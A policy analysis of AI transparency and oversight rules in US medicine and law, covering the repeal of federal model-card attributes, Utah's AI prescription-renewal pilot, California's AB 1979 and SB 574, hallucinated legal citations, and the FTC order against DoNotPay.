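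The cost argument is hard to assess. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, which is roughly the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. But that figure covers the entire rule, so it is little help in estimating what the cards cost. In 2024 ONC estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because hospitals would choose models that missed fewer cases. If even half of that had been right, the cards would have been worth more than the whole rule saves over ten years, which is about $1.1 billion before discounting. The economic case for repeal therefore depends on the benefits not having appeared, and ASTP/ONC said in its proposal that they had not.

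### How good was the evidence of low use?

ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also knew of no published research showing that the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well, and of no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

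Its positive evidence came from developers, who said that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with the attributes during care. The proposal cites a letter from the EHR Association, which represents health-record companies, dated April 16, 2025. The deadline for providing the attributes had passed only three and a half months earlier, and the association's members were the companies that had to write them. They may well be right about busy clinicians, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. (When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations, without mentioning source attributes.)

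The absence of published research is even weaker evidence, because the proposal appeared less than a year after the deadline. For a study to come out in that time, a hospital would have had to receive the cards and use them in a purchase or a safety review, and someone would have had to study the result and publish it. Even if committees across the country had been reading the cards, there might have been no published studies by December 2025.

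ASTP/ONC cited no records of who opened the cards. Any such records would be held by developers and hospitals. It did cite usage figures for another function in the same proposal, which merges medication lists from different providers. Customers of Epic, a large health-record company, used it to reconcile 66 million medications in 2024. ASTP/ONC proposed to drop that requirement too, reasoning that developers would keep such a popular function without a rule. That makes sense for a feature that helps sell the product, but less sense for a label, because a developer whose alert did badly at other hospitals has a reason to stop publishing the result even if many customers want to read it.

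The evidence also doesn't fully support ASTP/ONC's conclusion. The agency concluded that it had been wrong to expect the attributes to help "health care delivery organizations and health care professionals" decide whether to adopt or use a tool. It based this on the lack of public evidence and on developers' reports, which were about clinicians during care. An organization usually decides whether to adopt a tool months before its clinicians start using it.

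### The case for institutional readers

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, some commenters said the label's real readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Such a team could ask for it before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with what the tool did. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook for academic medical centers, lists the source attributes as a required item in its checklist for new clinical AI tools. The checklist shows how a committee could use them, but it is advice that hospitals may not follow.

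In August 2022 the California Department of Justice began an inquiry into how healthcare providers deal with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and said important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

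Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 responses to its March 2025 survey rated AI transparency as important, and the coalition has put model cards into use at 36 health systems. The survey is weak evidence, because people who join such a coalition probably care about transparency already, and respondents can call it important without reading a model card. The 36 health systems are better evidence because they took part, but neither fact shows that a card changed a decision.

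The opponents of repeal showed that hospitals lacked information and wanted it. Neither they nor ASTP/ONC showed whether committees had used the federal cards, which were about a year old, or whether patients were better off because of them.

The dispute over overlapping laws is easier to judge. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health providers from discriminating against patients and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. The source attributes included a tool's use of demographic data. Bonta argued that hospitals would find it much harder to comply without the cards. He seems to be right, because the duty falls on the hospital but the developer has the information. The duty is therefore an odd reason to stop requiring developers to share that information.

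The FDA covers only part of the gap. Under its decision support guidance, a sepsis alert would probably need review because it is urgent, but a readmission risk score might not. Bonta cited an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. The University of California, San Francisco reported that it double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often than others. Software that only schedules appointments is unlikely to be a medical device.

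A card does not reveal every problem of this kind. Bonta also described a widely used tool that selected patients for extra care, which a 2019 study in *Science* found to be biased against Black patients. The tool treated high health costs as a sign of medical need, and Black patients had lower costs partly because they had less access to care. A card stating that the tool predicted costs could have alerted a careful analyst, but an honest developer could instead have written that it "identifies patients with complex needs", which would have hidden the problem.

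### What low bedside use shows

Few clinicians probably opened the cards while treating patients. This is a serious problem for any warning that only a clinician can apply, such as the one about late vital signs. If such a warning matters, the developer should put it in the alert itself or have the software check the timing. Even when clinicians read a warning, it may change little.

For the other lines on the card, bedside use is mostly the wrong measure. If one pharmacist on a safety committee reads that a tool was never tested on children and has it switched off on the pediatric ward, that affects every child admitted afterward, even if no nurse ever opens the card. A requirement to publish test results can also affect developers before anyone reads them, because it is embarrassing to write "we have not tested this at any other hospital." To measure these effects, a researcher would have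 to check whether hospitals rejected, restricted or reconfigured tools after reading the cards, and whether developers ran more tests. Bonta proposed "revisiting, rather than retreating from" the model card if providers found it hard to use. An obvious experiment would have been to give clinicians a shorter card and committees the full one.

Losing the risk-management duty may matter as much as losing the label, because a label describes a tool at one point in time and the tool's accuracy can change. According to Nonalgorithmic, no federal requirement will now make developers monitor a predictive tool's performance after deployment. That is probably right for tools outside FDA review, but it is too broad for some FDA-regulated devices.

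Nonalgorithmic illustrates the value of such checks with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and after human review the figure was 84%. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. WISeR's vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which suggests that the funding line on a card matters. Nobody could have predicted the 58% from even a complete card. People know it because someone recorded the decisions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

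### California's SB 503

California's SB 503 takes effect on January 1, 2027, four days after the federal attributes lapse. It requires developers to give deployers a statement of a tool's intended uses and foreseeable risks. The complaint that nurses do not read labels is a much weaker objection to this rule, because the statement goes to the hospital.

The federal list also included intended uses. California's wording on risks is stricter in one respect, because it includes foreseeable risks. HTI-1 covered only known risks, the same gap as in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. A foreseeable risk can be one the developer has not observed but should have expected, such as a sepsis alert performing worse in a rural hospital after being trained only on city patients.

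The federal list was much more specific about evidence. Developers had to disclose the training data, validation, measured performance, funding source and maintenance plan. A developer could describe a sepsis alert's uses and risks quite fully without revealing that it had caught only 60% of cases elsewhere. A committee reading that description would know roughly what to worry about, but not how many false alarms to expect.

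Developers that sell nationally may send the California statement to all their customers, since they have to write it anyway. A hospital outside California that wants the rest of the information can follow Nonalgorithmic's advice and sign a purchase contract that requires the developer to supply the 31 attributes, and to supply them again with every model update. Large health systems can probably insist on that. Small rural hospitals have less bargaining power, and their patients are also the least likely to resemble the training data.

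## When must a medical AI system decline a case or pass it to a clinician?

A label stating a medical AI system's limits protects a patient only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Some systems now work with no clinician present, so often nobody can do that when a case comes up. A man who asks a chatbot to renew his blood thinner is unlikely to know which patients its developer tested it on, and a medical assistant who photographs a patient's retina for an AI system may have no training in eye disease. The developer must therefore design the software to recognize at least some of the cases it should not handle and pass them to a person, or staff must filter those cases out first.

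### A retinal test that can give no result

IDx-DR is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorized it to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff in a doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it found more than mild retinopathy. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

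The trial behind the authorization, led by the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care offices who had diabetes and no known retinopathy. A separate reading center graded more detailed images of the same eyes to provide a reference diagnosis. Of the 852 people with a usable reference diagnosis, 819 (96%) received a result from the software. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected about 173, a sensitivity of 87%.

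That figure leaves out the 33 people who received no result. The table shows how much including them could change it, with the most extreme case in the last column. If retinopathy was as common among them as among the others, about 8 had it.

| How to count the 33 people | Sensitivity if 8 had retinopathy | Sensitivity if all 33 had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 87% | 87% |
| Count them as missed | 84% | 75% |
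| Count them as sent to a specialist | 88% | 89% |

How to count patients whose photographs the software rejects depends on what happens to them afterward. If they all see an eye specialist, some healthy people have an unnecessary appointment, but no cases are missed. If none of them follows up, the test has missed every case among them. A maker can raise the test's sensitivity among patients who get a result by making the software reject more of the hard photographs. A clinic comparing two tests therefore needs to know how many patients get no result from each, as well as how accurate the results are.

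The FDA's special controls for this type of software are in section 886.1100 of eCFR's *Title 21*. The FDA (2020) cleared EyeArt, another retinopathy test, under that section, and the FDA (2021) cleared an IDx-DR submission under it. The maker must provide a program to train operators to take good images and must test how the training affects their performance. The labeling must warn users about anything in the photography that reduces image quality. It must also warn them that the device should not be used to screen for other diseases and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care.

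The rule doesn't expressly require the software to reject a poor photograph, but the maker must plan for operator failures and incorrect patient reports, and publish the device's performance for each output. Software that guessed at blurred images would probably do worse in the required trials, so makers have a good reason to include a rejection output. The rule could easily also require them to print the rejection rate next to the sensitivity.

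An image-quality check also covers only one kind of limit. The trial enrolled people with no known retinopathy, but a sharp photograph of someone already diagnosed with it could pass the check. Staff have to ask about previous diagnoses, much as a clinic using a skin-lesion tool has to check the patient's age.

Software for chest X-rays could report only the scans it rated most likely to be normal and leave the rest to radiologists. Suppose it reported 200 of every 1,000 scans. Radiologists would save less than a fifth of their time, since clearly normal scans are quick to read. If one in 500 of the scans the software reported was abnormal, four patients in every 10,000 would have an abnormal scan that no radiologist saw. The US FDA's category for triage software would not cover such a product.

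### Utah's limits on prescription renewals

Prescribing usually requires a license, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against companies testing new technology. Doctronic, a health chatbot company, uses the sandbox to renew prescriptions by AI for $4. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

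The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed a contract in October 2025 that is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in its published form. It allows an AI to renew prescriptions for 192 medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.

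| Situation | What the agreement requires |
| --- | --- |
| The medicine is not on the list | The AI may not renew it |
| The AI cannot match the patient to the bottle or read the prescription | It declines and gives an email address for technical support |
| Pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule | A provider licensed in Utah takes over |
| The case falls outside guidelines, is complex, or raises a safety concern | A physician decides |
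| The patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician | A physician reviews the request |

The first three limits are fairly easy to write into software. The fourth is harder to check from outside, because the agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without defining them. The list of medicines is also less cautious than it sounds, since it includes not only melatonin and vitamin E but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.

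Doctronic must tell users who it is, that they are talking to an AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. None of these disclosures covers where the AI is likely to be wrong. Utah relies almost entirely on deferral to handle those cases, and to some extent on pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician.

Deferral rules work only on information the system has. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Levothyroxine (for thyroid disease) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure) are on the system's renewal list, and both need blood tests for safe use. The AI asks whether the patient has had the tests, but the researchers found nothing in public materials showing that it has access to the results.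 A patient who was tested but never heard that the result was abnormal could answer every question honestly and still get the renewal.

In May, Utah considered whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because many clinicians renew without speaking to the patient, although a patient's regular doctor can at least check the record.

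### Early reviews and results

Under the agreement, a physician reviews the decisions for the first 250 patients before anything goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the review happens afterward. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's account is similar. The medicine list has nine classes, so counting by class would mean up to 2,250 advance reviews.

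Events in 2026 fit the slower version better. About three months after launch, every request still needed a clinician's authorization, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to fully automate the process soon.

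Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Nonalgorithmic, which takes these figures from local reporting, does not report what happened to the rest. Physicians may have taken over many of them, which would suggest the system is cautious. But some patients may have failed the identity check or given up because the software could not read their pill bottles, and those cases would be weak evidence about safety.

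Doctronic says that its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If they had reviewed 600 renewals, 13 would be about 2%, roughly compatible with the company's figure. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on the medicine, and a single agreement rate for all 192 medicines obscures the differences. Wrongly renewing flecainide, for example, is much more dangerous than wrongly renewing vitamin E.

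In a letter to the state, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. According to Perrone, the signers wanted the state to halt the program, and none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor.

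Utah expanded the experiment instead. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that new pilots would cover acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on by then. Doctronic's agreement was for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and its pilot was still running on December 1.

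Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a permanent law that the state has also drafted for the 2027 session. Any system that acts before a clinician reviews its output would need a sandbox agreement. For a review to count as "meaningful", a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and have the authority to change or reject it. Review would not count if the clinician were too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly.

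| Stage of the pilot | When a physician looks | Meaningful review under the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 250 patients | Before the prescription goes out | Yes, if the physician has enough time and information |
| Next 1,000 patients | Afterward | No |
| Later patients | Afterward, for 5–10% of renewals | No |

The last two stages could still go ahead under a sandbox agreement. But the state could not describe them as physician-reviewed care, and the agreement could not waive malpractice liability.

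### California's ban on independent AI

California's AB 1979, by contrast, bars health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed professional. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Medical Board of California (2026) materials on the bill also describe a ban on using AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such functions. Without this second ban, a clinic could have an assistant carry out the software's decisions and say that a person had done the work.

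Ordinary decision support remains legal. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that when a system's output informs a patient's care, the provider must take reasonable steps to make sure a licensed professional keeps independent judgment. An earlier version of the bill, from March, would have banned AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). Read literally, that could have ruled out software that suggested a diagnosis for a doctor to check.

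The law does not seem to list the functions it covers, so a provider has to look them up in California's licensing laws. A clinic that let an AI renew prescriptions the way Doctronic's does in its later stages would almost certainly break the law. The retinopathy test is a harder case. A clinic could argue that the software only produces a test result and that a physician decides what to do about it. But the FDA authorized IDx-DR to give that result without a clinician's interpretation, which seems very close to performing a function independently. The clinic's argument is weak if nobody with a license looks at a negative result before the patient goes home. FDA authorization does not settle whether the clinic complies with state law, because states regulate who may practice medicine.

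AB 1979 also regulates the provider that uses the tool more than the company that makes it. According to CalMatters' summary of a mid-2026 version, the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians. A technology company that sold advice directly to patients might not count as a covered provider, but it could still face California's older laws against practicing without a license.

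SB 503, which takes effect on the same day, will give providers some help in meeting their obligations. Reed Smith reports that developers must supply summaries of their training data and explain how they evaluated the system's performance and limitations, in addition to the statement of uses and risks. Doctors can better judge a recommendation if they, or a colleague on a committee, have read this information.

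### Closing some cases or none

Utah's agreement specifies which cases the AI may close, while AB 1979 does not let it close any that require a license. Utah's approach makes it possible to test the system on exactly the cases it will handle and to widen or narrow the list as results come in. It can also help people who have trouble seeing a doctor. Its main weakness is that the system must detect cases that are not on the list, which is difficult, and no one reviews the ones it wrongly accepts.

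California's approach relies on the doctor rather than on the software recognizing its own limits, but the doctor may not do much better. In figures NICE collected on the skin-lesion tool DERM, human review of "benign" results caught only about three in five of the cancers the software had missed. A doctor who approved one AI renewal a minute for eight hours would sign 480 a day, all of which would officially count as closed by the doctor rather than the AI.

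*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) quotes the bill as requiring that a professional's "ability" to exercise judgment be preserved, which leaves room for this. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review is much better, and California could adopt it without allowing any autonomous AI. Adopting it would also make the ban more expensive, because providers would have to pay for enough clinician time to do the reviews properly. That money might do more good elsewhere if the reviews are for low-risk renewals, but probably not if they are for blood thinners.

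### What deferral costs

Someone still has to handle a deferred case. If the 1,700 or so requests that Doctronic's AI did not complete all went to physicians, the pilot removed at most a quarter of their work, before counting reviews of the renewals it did complete. At 100,000 requests a year and the same completion rate, physicians would still handle about 75,000. The rate might improve after the pilot's first stage, but part of any improvement could come from looser thresholds.

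Delay can be dangerous too. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner on Friday evening and waits until Tuesday for a physician may be worse off than one who gets a slightly careless renewal. Doctronic said in its application that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, so "see your doctor" can mean a long wait or a long drive. The company also offered video visits for $39, almost ten times the price of a renewal. Its agreement uses the time from a request to its arrival at the pharmacy as a benchmark in the third stage. This will miss the worst delays because the time can't be measured for requests that never reach a pharmacy.

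Some groups of patients are likely to face these drawbacks more often. Cataracts and small pupils make the retina harder to photograph, and both are more common in older people. Patients with several illnesses take more medicines, so they are more likely to trigger a drug-interaction check. DERM's users filter out lesions on palms, soles and nails, and a larger share of melanomas occur at these sites in people with dark skin than in people with lighter skin.

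The effect may not show up in accuracy figures at all. Suppose a retinal test is equally accurate in two groups of 1,000 people whenever it gives an answer, but rejects 4% of one group and 20% of the other. If 30% of the people it rejects never see a specialist, 12 people in the first group go unscreened and 60 in the second. Doctronic has to report how many requests its AI denies, but the state plans to look at effects on specific groups of patients only in a later stage of the pilot.

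Liability may lead developers to defer too many cases. Utah's draft would let a patient sue whoever controls an autonomous system as if that party were a health care provider. A developer could then pay heavily for a wrong renewal, while an unnecessary referral would mostly burden the patient and the physician. To balance this incentive, a regulator could require developers to publish the share of cases they defer, broken down by patient group, and how many of those patients a clinician eventually saw.

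## How do the rules for lawyers and legal services limit what an AI tool may take on?

Legal regulators mostly deal with the lawyer, not the software. A company that sells research or drafting software to law firms usually doesn't have to describe it to a regulator first, as the maker of a tool for checking moles does. But a lawyer who files a false document can be punished whether a person or a program wrote it. When no lawyer is involved, the main question is whether the service needs a license.

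### What lawyers must understand, check and disclose

The American Bar Association (ABA) explained how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but most states' conduct rules follow the ABA's model.

Under the duty of competence, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, and has to keep up as the tool changes. The lawyer may rely on someone else's expertise, but nobody is required to write a description of the tool's abilities and limits. A lawyer can ask the vendor for test results, but the vendor isn't required to have any.

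How much of the output a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract after comparing a sample of the summaries with the contracts and finding them accurate. The size of the sample matters. If a tool gets one summary in ten wrong, there is about a 4% chance that a check of 30 summaries will find no errors, so a clean sample of 30 does not fully rule out 50 bad summaries in a set of 500. A sample of that size might be enough for a first look at the contracts, but not for promising a buyer that none of them contains a certain clause.

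The ABA also accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking. This was optimistic, because such a design was evidently a poor guide to reliability when the ABA wrote its opinion. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading legal research tools hallucinated (produced false or unsupported statements) 17% to 33% of the time. Newer models make fewer such mistakes.

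The opinion does not require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI.

| Situation | Must the lawyer tell the client? |
| --- | --- |
| The client asks | Yes |
| The output will influence a significant decision, such as how to assess the likely result of a lawsuit | Yes |
| The lawyer wants to enter the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type | Yes, and the client must give informed consent |
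| The use of AI affects the basis of the fee | Yes |
| The lawyer uses AI to generate ideas and checks the result | Often not |

Even when a lawyer discloses the use of AI, the client may learn only that the lawyer used it, and not where the tool tends to fail. Informed consent is a partial exception, because it requires the lawyer to explain the risks to confidentiality.

Lawyers must also check the authorities they cite and correct false statements to a court. Managers must set policies on AI and train their staff. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent, including time spent reviewing the AI's draft. Under a fixed fee, that review time reduces the lawyer's profit.

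### California's SB 574 and other recent rules

California has turned some of these duties into a statute. Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, after the legislature had passed it without a single vote against. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California bills signed this year. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires a lawyer who uses generative AI to:

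- keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorized people can access
- take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors
- disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents submitted to it

A separate provision bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) describes a late amendment that changed "the attorney" to "an attorney", so one member of a legal team can presumably do the checking. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decisions to generative AI.

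The broadest rule is that an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". The new section defines neither delegation nor the practice of law. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the bill as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs. This reading seems fair because the same section regulates lawyers who use AI to assist them. But it doesn't settle whether a lawyer who spends two minutes on a 30-page AI draft has fully handed over the work, much as California's new rule for doctors doesn't settle whether a rushed approval is enough.

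The disclosure to the court is a general warning, the same for every output. If most lawyers use AI for something, judges will see the same sentence on most filings and won't learn from it which paragraph to check. The sanctions are also milder than they appear, because a lawyer can avoid a penalty under that section by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days of receiving a motion for sanctions. The court must allow the same period when it acts on its own initiative. Other penalties remain possible, including discipline by the State Bar.

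*California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) cites the law firm Holland & Knight's view that California is one of the first states to regulate this use explicitly. According to UNC Law Library, another state has amended its court rules so that filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

English regulators have mostly reminded solicitors of duties they already had. In August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, issued a warning about inaccurate citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026) reports that the SRA was also investigating possible cases. One reaction, quoted in the headline of Cox (2026), was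 *'Shocked it has taken them so long'*. Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, added that they remain accountable when they use AI. In October, Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) reported that the official statement of what a competent solicitor can do was set to include provisions on AI.

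None of these rules requires the tool itself to give a warning. A research program can answer a question about a country whose law it does not cover, or cite a case it has not found in any database, without warning the lawyer. The vendor may add a warning because customers want one, and a law firm can require one by contract, but if the warning is missing, only the lawyer has broken a professional rule.

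### Have duties to verify stopped invented citations?

Invented citations are a good test of these duties because they are the errors a duty to verify should be most likely to catch. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. The lawyer's name is on the document, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had invented. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the count at 2,334 on November 23, 2026. Of these, 944 were from before 2026 and 1,390 were from 2026, with 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth so far.

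The problem has clearly grown, though at first sight it now appears to be shrinking. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Only around 70 came before 2025, so most of the rise followed the ABA's opinion. The opinion plainly did not prevent the rise, but it may have prevented some cases, since lawyers were also using AI much more.

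The decline is less certain, because decisions often reach the database late. It now lists 944 decisions from before 2026, but at the end of 2025 it listed only 712, about a quarter fewer. If the third quarter of 2026 has a similar gap, its true total is about 500, which is higher than the first quarter's current figure. The delay seems to be continuing. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 cases in the database as of October 10, and by late November the database had grown by 150. That is more than the 117 cases it listed for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The fourth-quarter figure is low enough that some of the decline is probably real, but its size will be unclear until the late decisions are added.

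Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. If that is right, duties to verify contributed little to it. Charlotin also told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", which is reasonable given how many documents courts receive. But the database can include only cases where someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it.

The 2,334 cases also include people who represent themselves and have no professional duty to verify what they file, so the total is not a count of lawyers who broke a rule. Stanford CIS had to exclude them before analyzing which American lawyers submit such filings.

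Some lawyers misuse AI repeatedly. Charlotin's entry for *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, decided in Mississippi in December 2025, lists one invented case and three misrepresented ones. The court found five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, even though the attorneys had attended training. It disqualified the attorneys, fined them and ordered an audit of all their past filings. An audit seems much more useful than another reminder, because it requires someone to look up the citations.

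In June 2025, the High Court in England heard two such cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research. The judges noted that lawyers already had plenty of guidance on AI and concluded that guidance alone was not enough. By September 2026, Lee (2026) had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*.

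Checking that a case exists catches only the crudest errors. The three misrepresented cases in *Billups* were real, so a lawyer would have had to read them to see the problem. AI can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a brief containing police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer could have found that error only by checking the trial record, which takes much longer than looking up a citation.

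### Legal information and legal advice

When a tenant uses a chatbot without a lawyer, nobody has a duty to check its answers. The limit on such a tool comes from the rules against the unauthorized practice of law, which means doing legal work that requires a license without having one. American states define the practice of law differently and often loosely, but a common test is whether someone applies the law to a particular person's situation.

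Suppose the tenant has received an eviction notice. A page explaining how long tenants in the state generally have to respond is legal information. A reply such as "your landlord served this notice incorrectly, so file the attached answer by Thursday" is much closer to legal advice. Software can move from one to the other in a single conversation as the tenant supplies more facts, and as its answers become more useful, they are more likely to require a law license.

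Many services add the words "this is not legal advice", but that does not settle the matter, because courts have usually looked at what the service does. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in documents such as wills and leases, amounted to the unauthorized practice of law. The program had a notice saying that it could not provide specific information for the user's exact situation. *In re Reynoso*, a 2007 federal appeals court decision, reached a similar result under California law for a website that prepared bankruptcy forms and chose which of the debtor's property to claim as exempt.

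The Texas legislature then excluded software from the practice of law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set aside the ruling against Quicken. The disclaimer has this effect only because of the statute, so the same program with the same disclaimer could be unlawful in another state.

The Texas exception benefits makers but does little for users. The required disclaimer is the same for a simple will and a custody dispute, and a maker can comply without testing the program on either.

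Unauthorized-practice rules also discourage companies from saying exactly what their legal software does. A medical device maker has to state an intended use, but a legal software company that announced "this tool tells tenants in Ohio whether their eviction notice is valid" would be creating evidence that it was practicing law without a license. Describing the product as general information is safer for the company, but it tells the tenant almost nothing about what the tool actually covers.

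English law restricts less legal work. Anyone may give general legal advice, although immigration advice has its own rules. Only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorization. A chatbot can therefore comment on a contract without authorization, but a service that runs a court claim for a client needs it.

### The order against DoNotPay

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and sold Americans a subscription, typically $36 every two months, that included help with legal documents, parking tickets and small claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, set out its objections in its *Complaint* of January 2025.

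According to the FTC, a user who wanted to sue over an assault had to give the chatbot only a short phrase describing the incident. If the user typed further questions or concerns, the chatbot thanked the user and explained how to edit a profile. It then produced a half-page demand letter. The company had not employed or retained lawyers to test its legal features, and its staff had not tested most of them for accuracy. The company also advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the service could not do this. A quotation on the company's website that seemed to come from the *Los Angeles Times* was from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young people's writing.

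The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as tests by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. The ban also covers any other online product the company controls that is supposed to do professional work, including medicine and accounting. The company must also keep any test results and complaints that cast doubt on its claims. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

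DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, equal to about 900 annual subscriptions at $36 every two months. It also had to email a notice to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC's case page describes this notice as "warning them about the limitations of law-related features on the service", but the text attached to the order only reports the settlement, mentions that the company lacked proof for its claims about demand letters and small-claims cases, and promises better advertising. It doesn't explain what might be wrong with a document the customer has already used.

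A customer who sent a DoNotPay letter in 2022 and was still waiting for a reply would have needed to know that the program might have missed a filing deadline and that a lawyer should look at the claim quickly. The company had 180 days from the order to send the notice, so the notice could arrive as late as July 2025, when the filing deadline might well have passed.

The order also doesn't stop DoNotPay from producing legal documents. According to the FTC, the State Bar of California had opened an investigation into unauthorized practice in November 2021. In January 2022 the chief executive promised to stop using the "robot lawyer" description, but the company continued to use it. The bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, and DoNotPay replied that it had removed the description and its legal document products from its website. The FTC still found the description in the company's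 app store listings that November. Much of the dispute was about this description, and removing it would not improve the letters the company produces.

### Utah and Arizona

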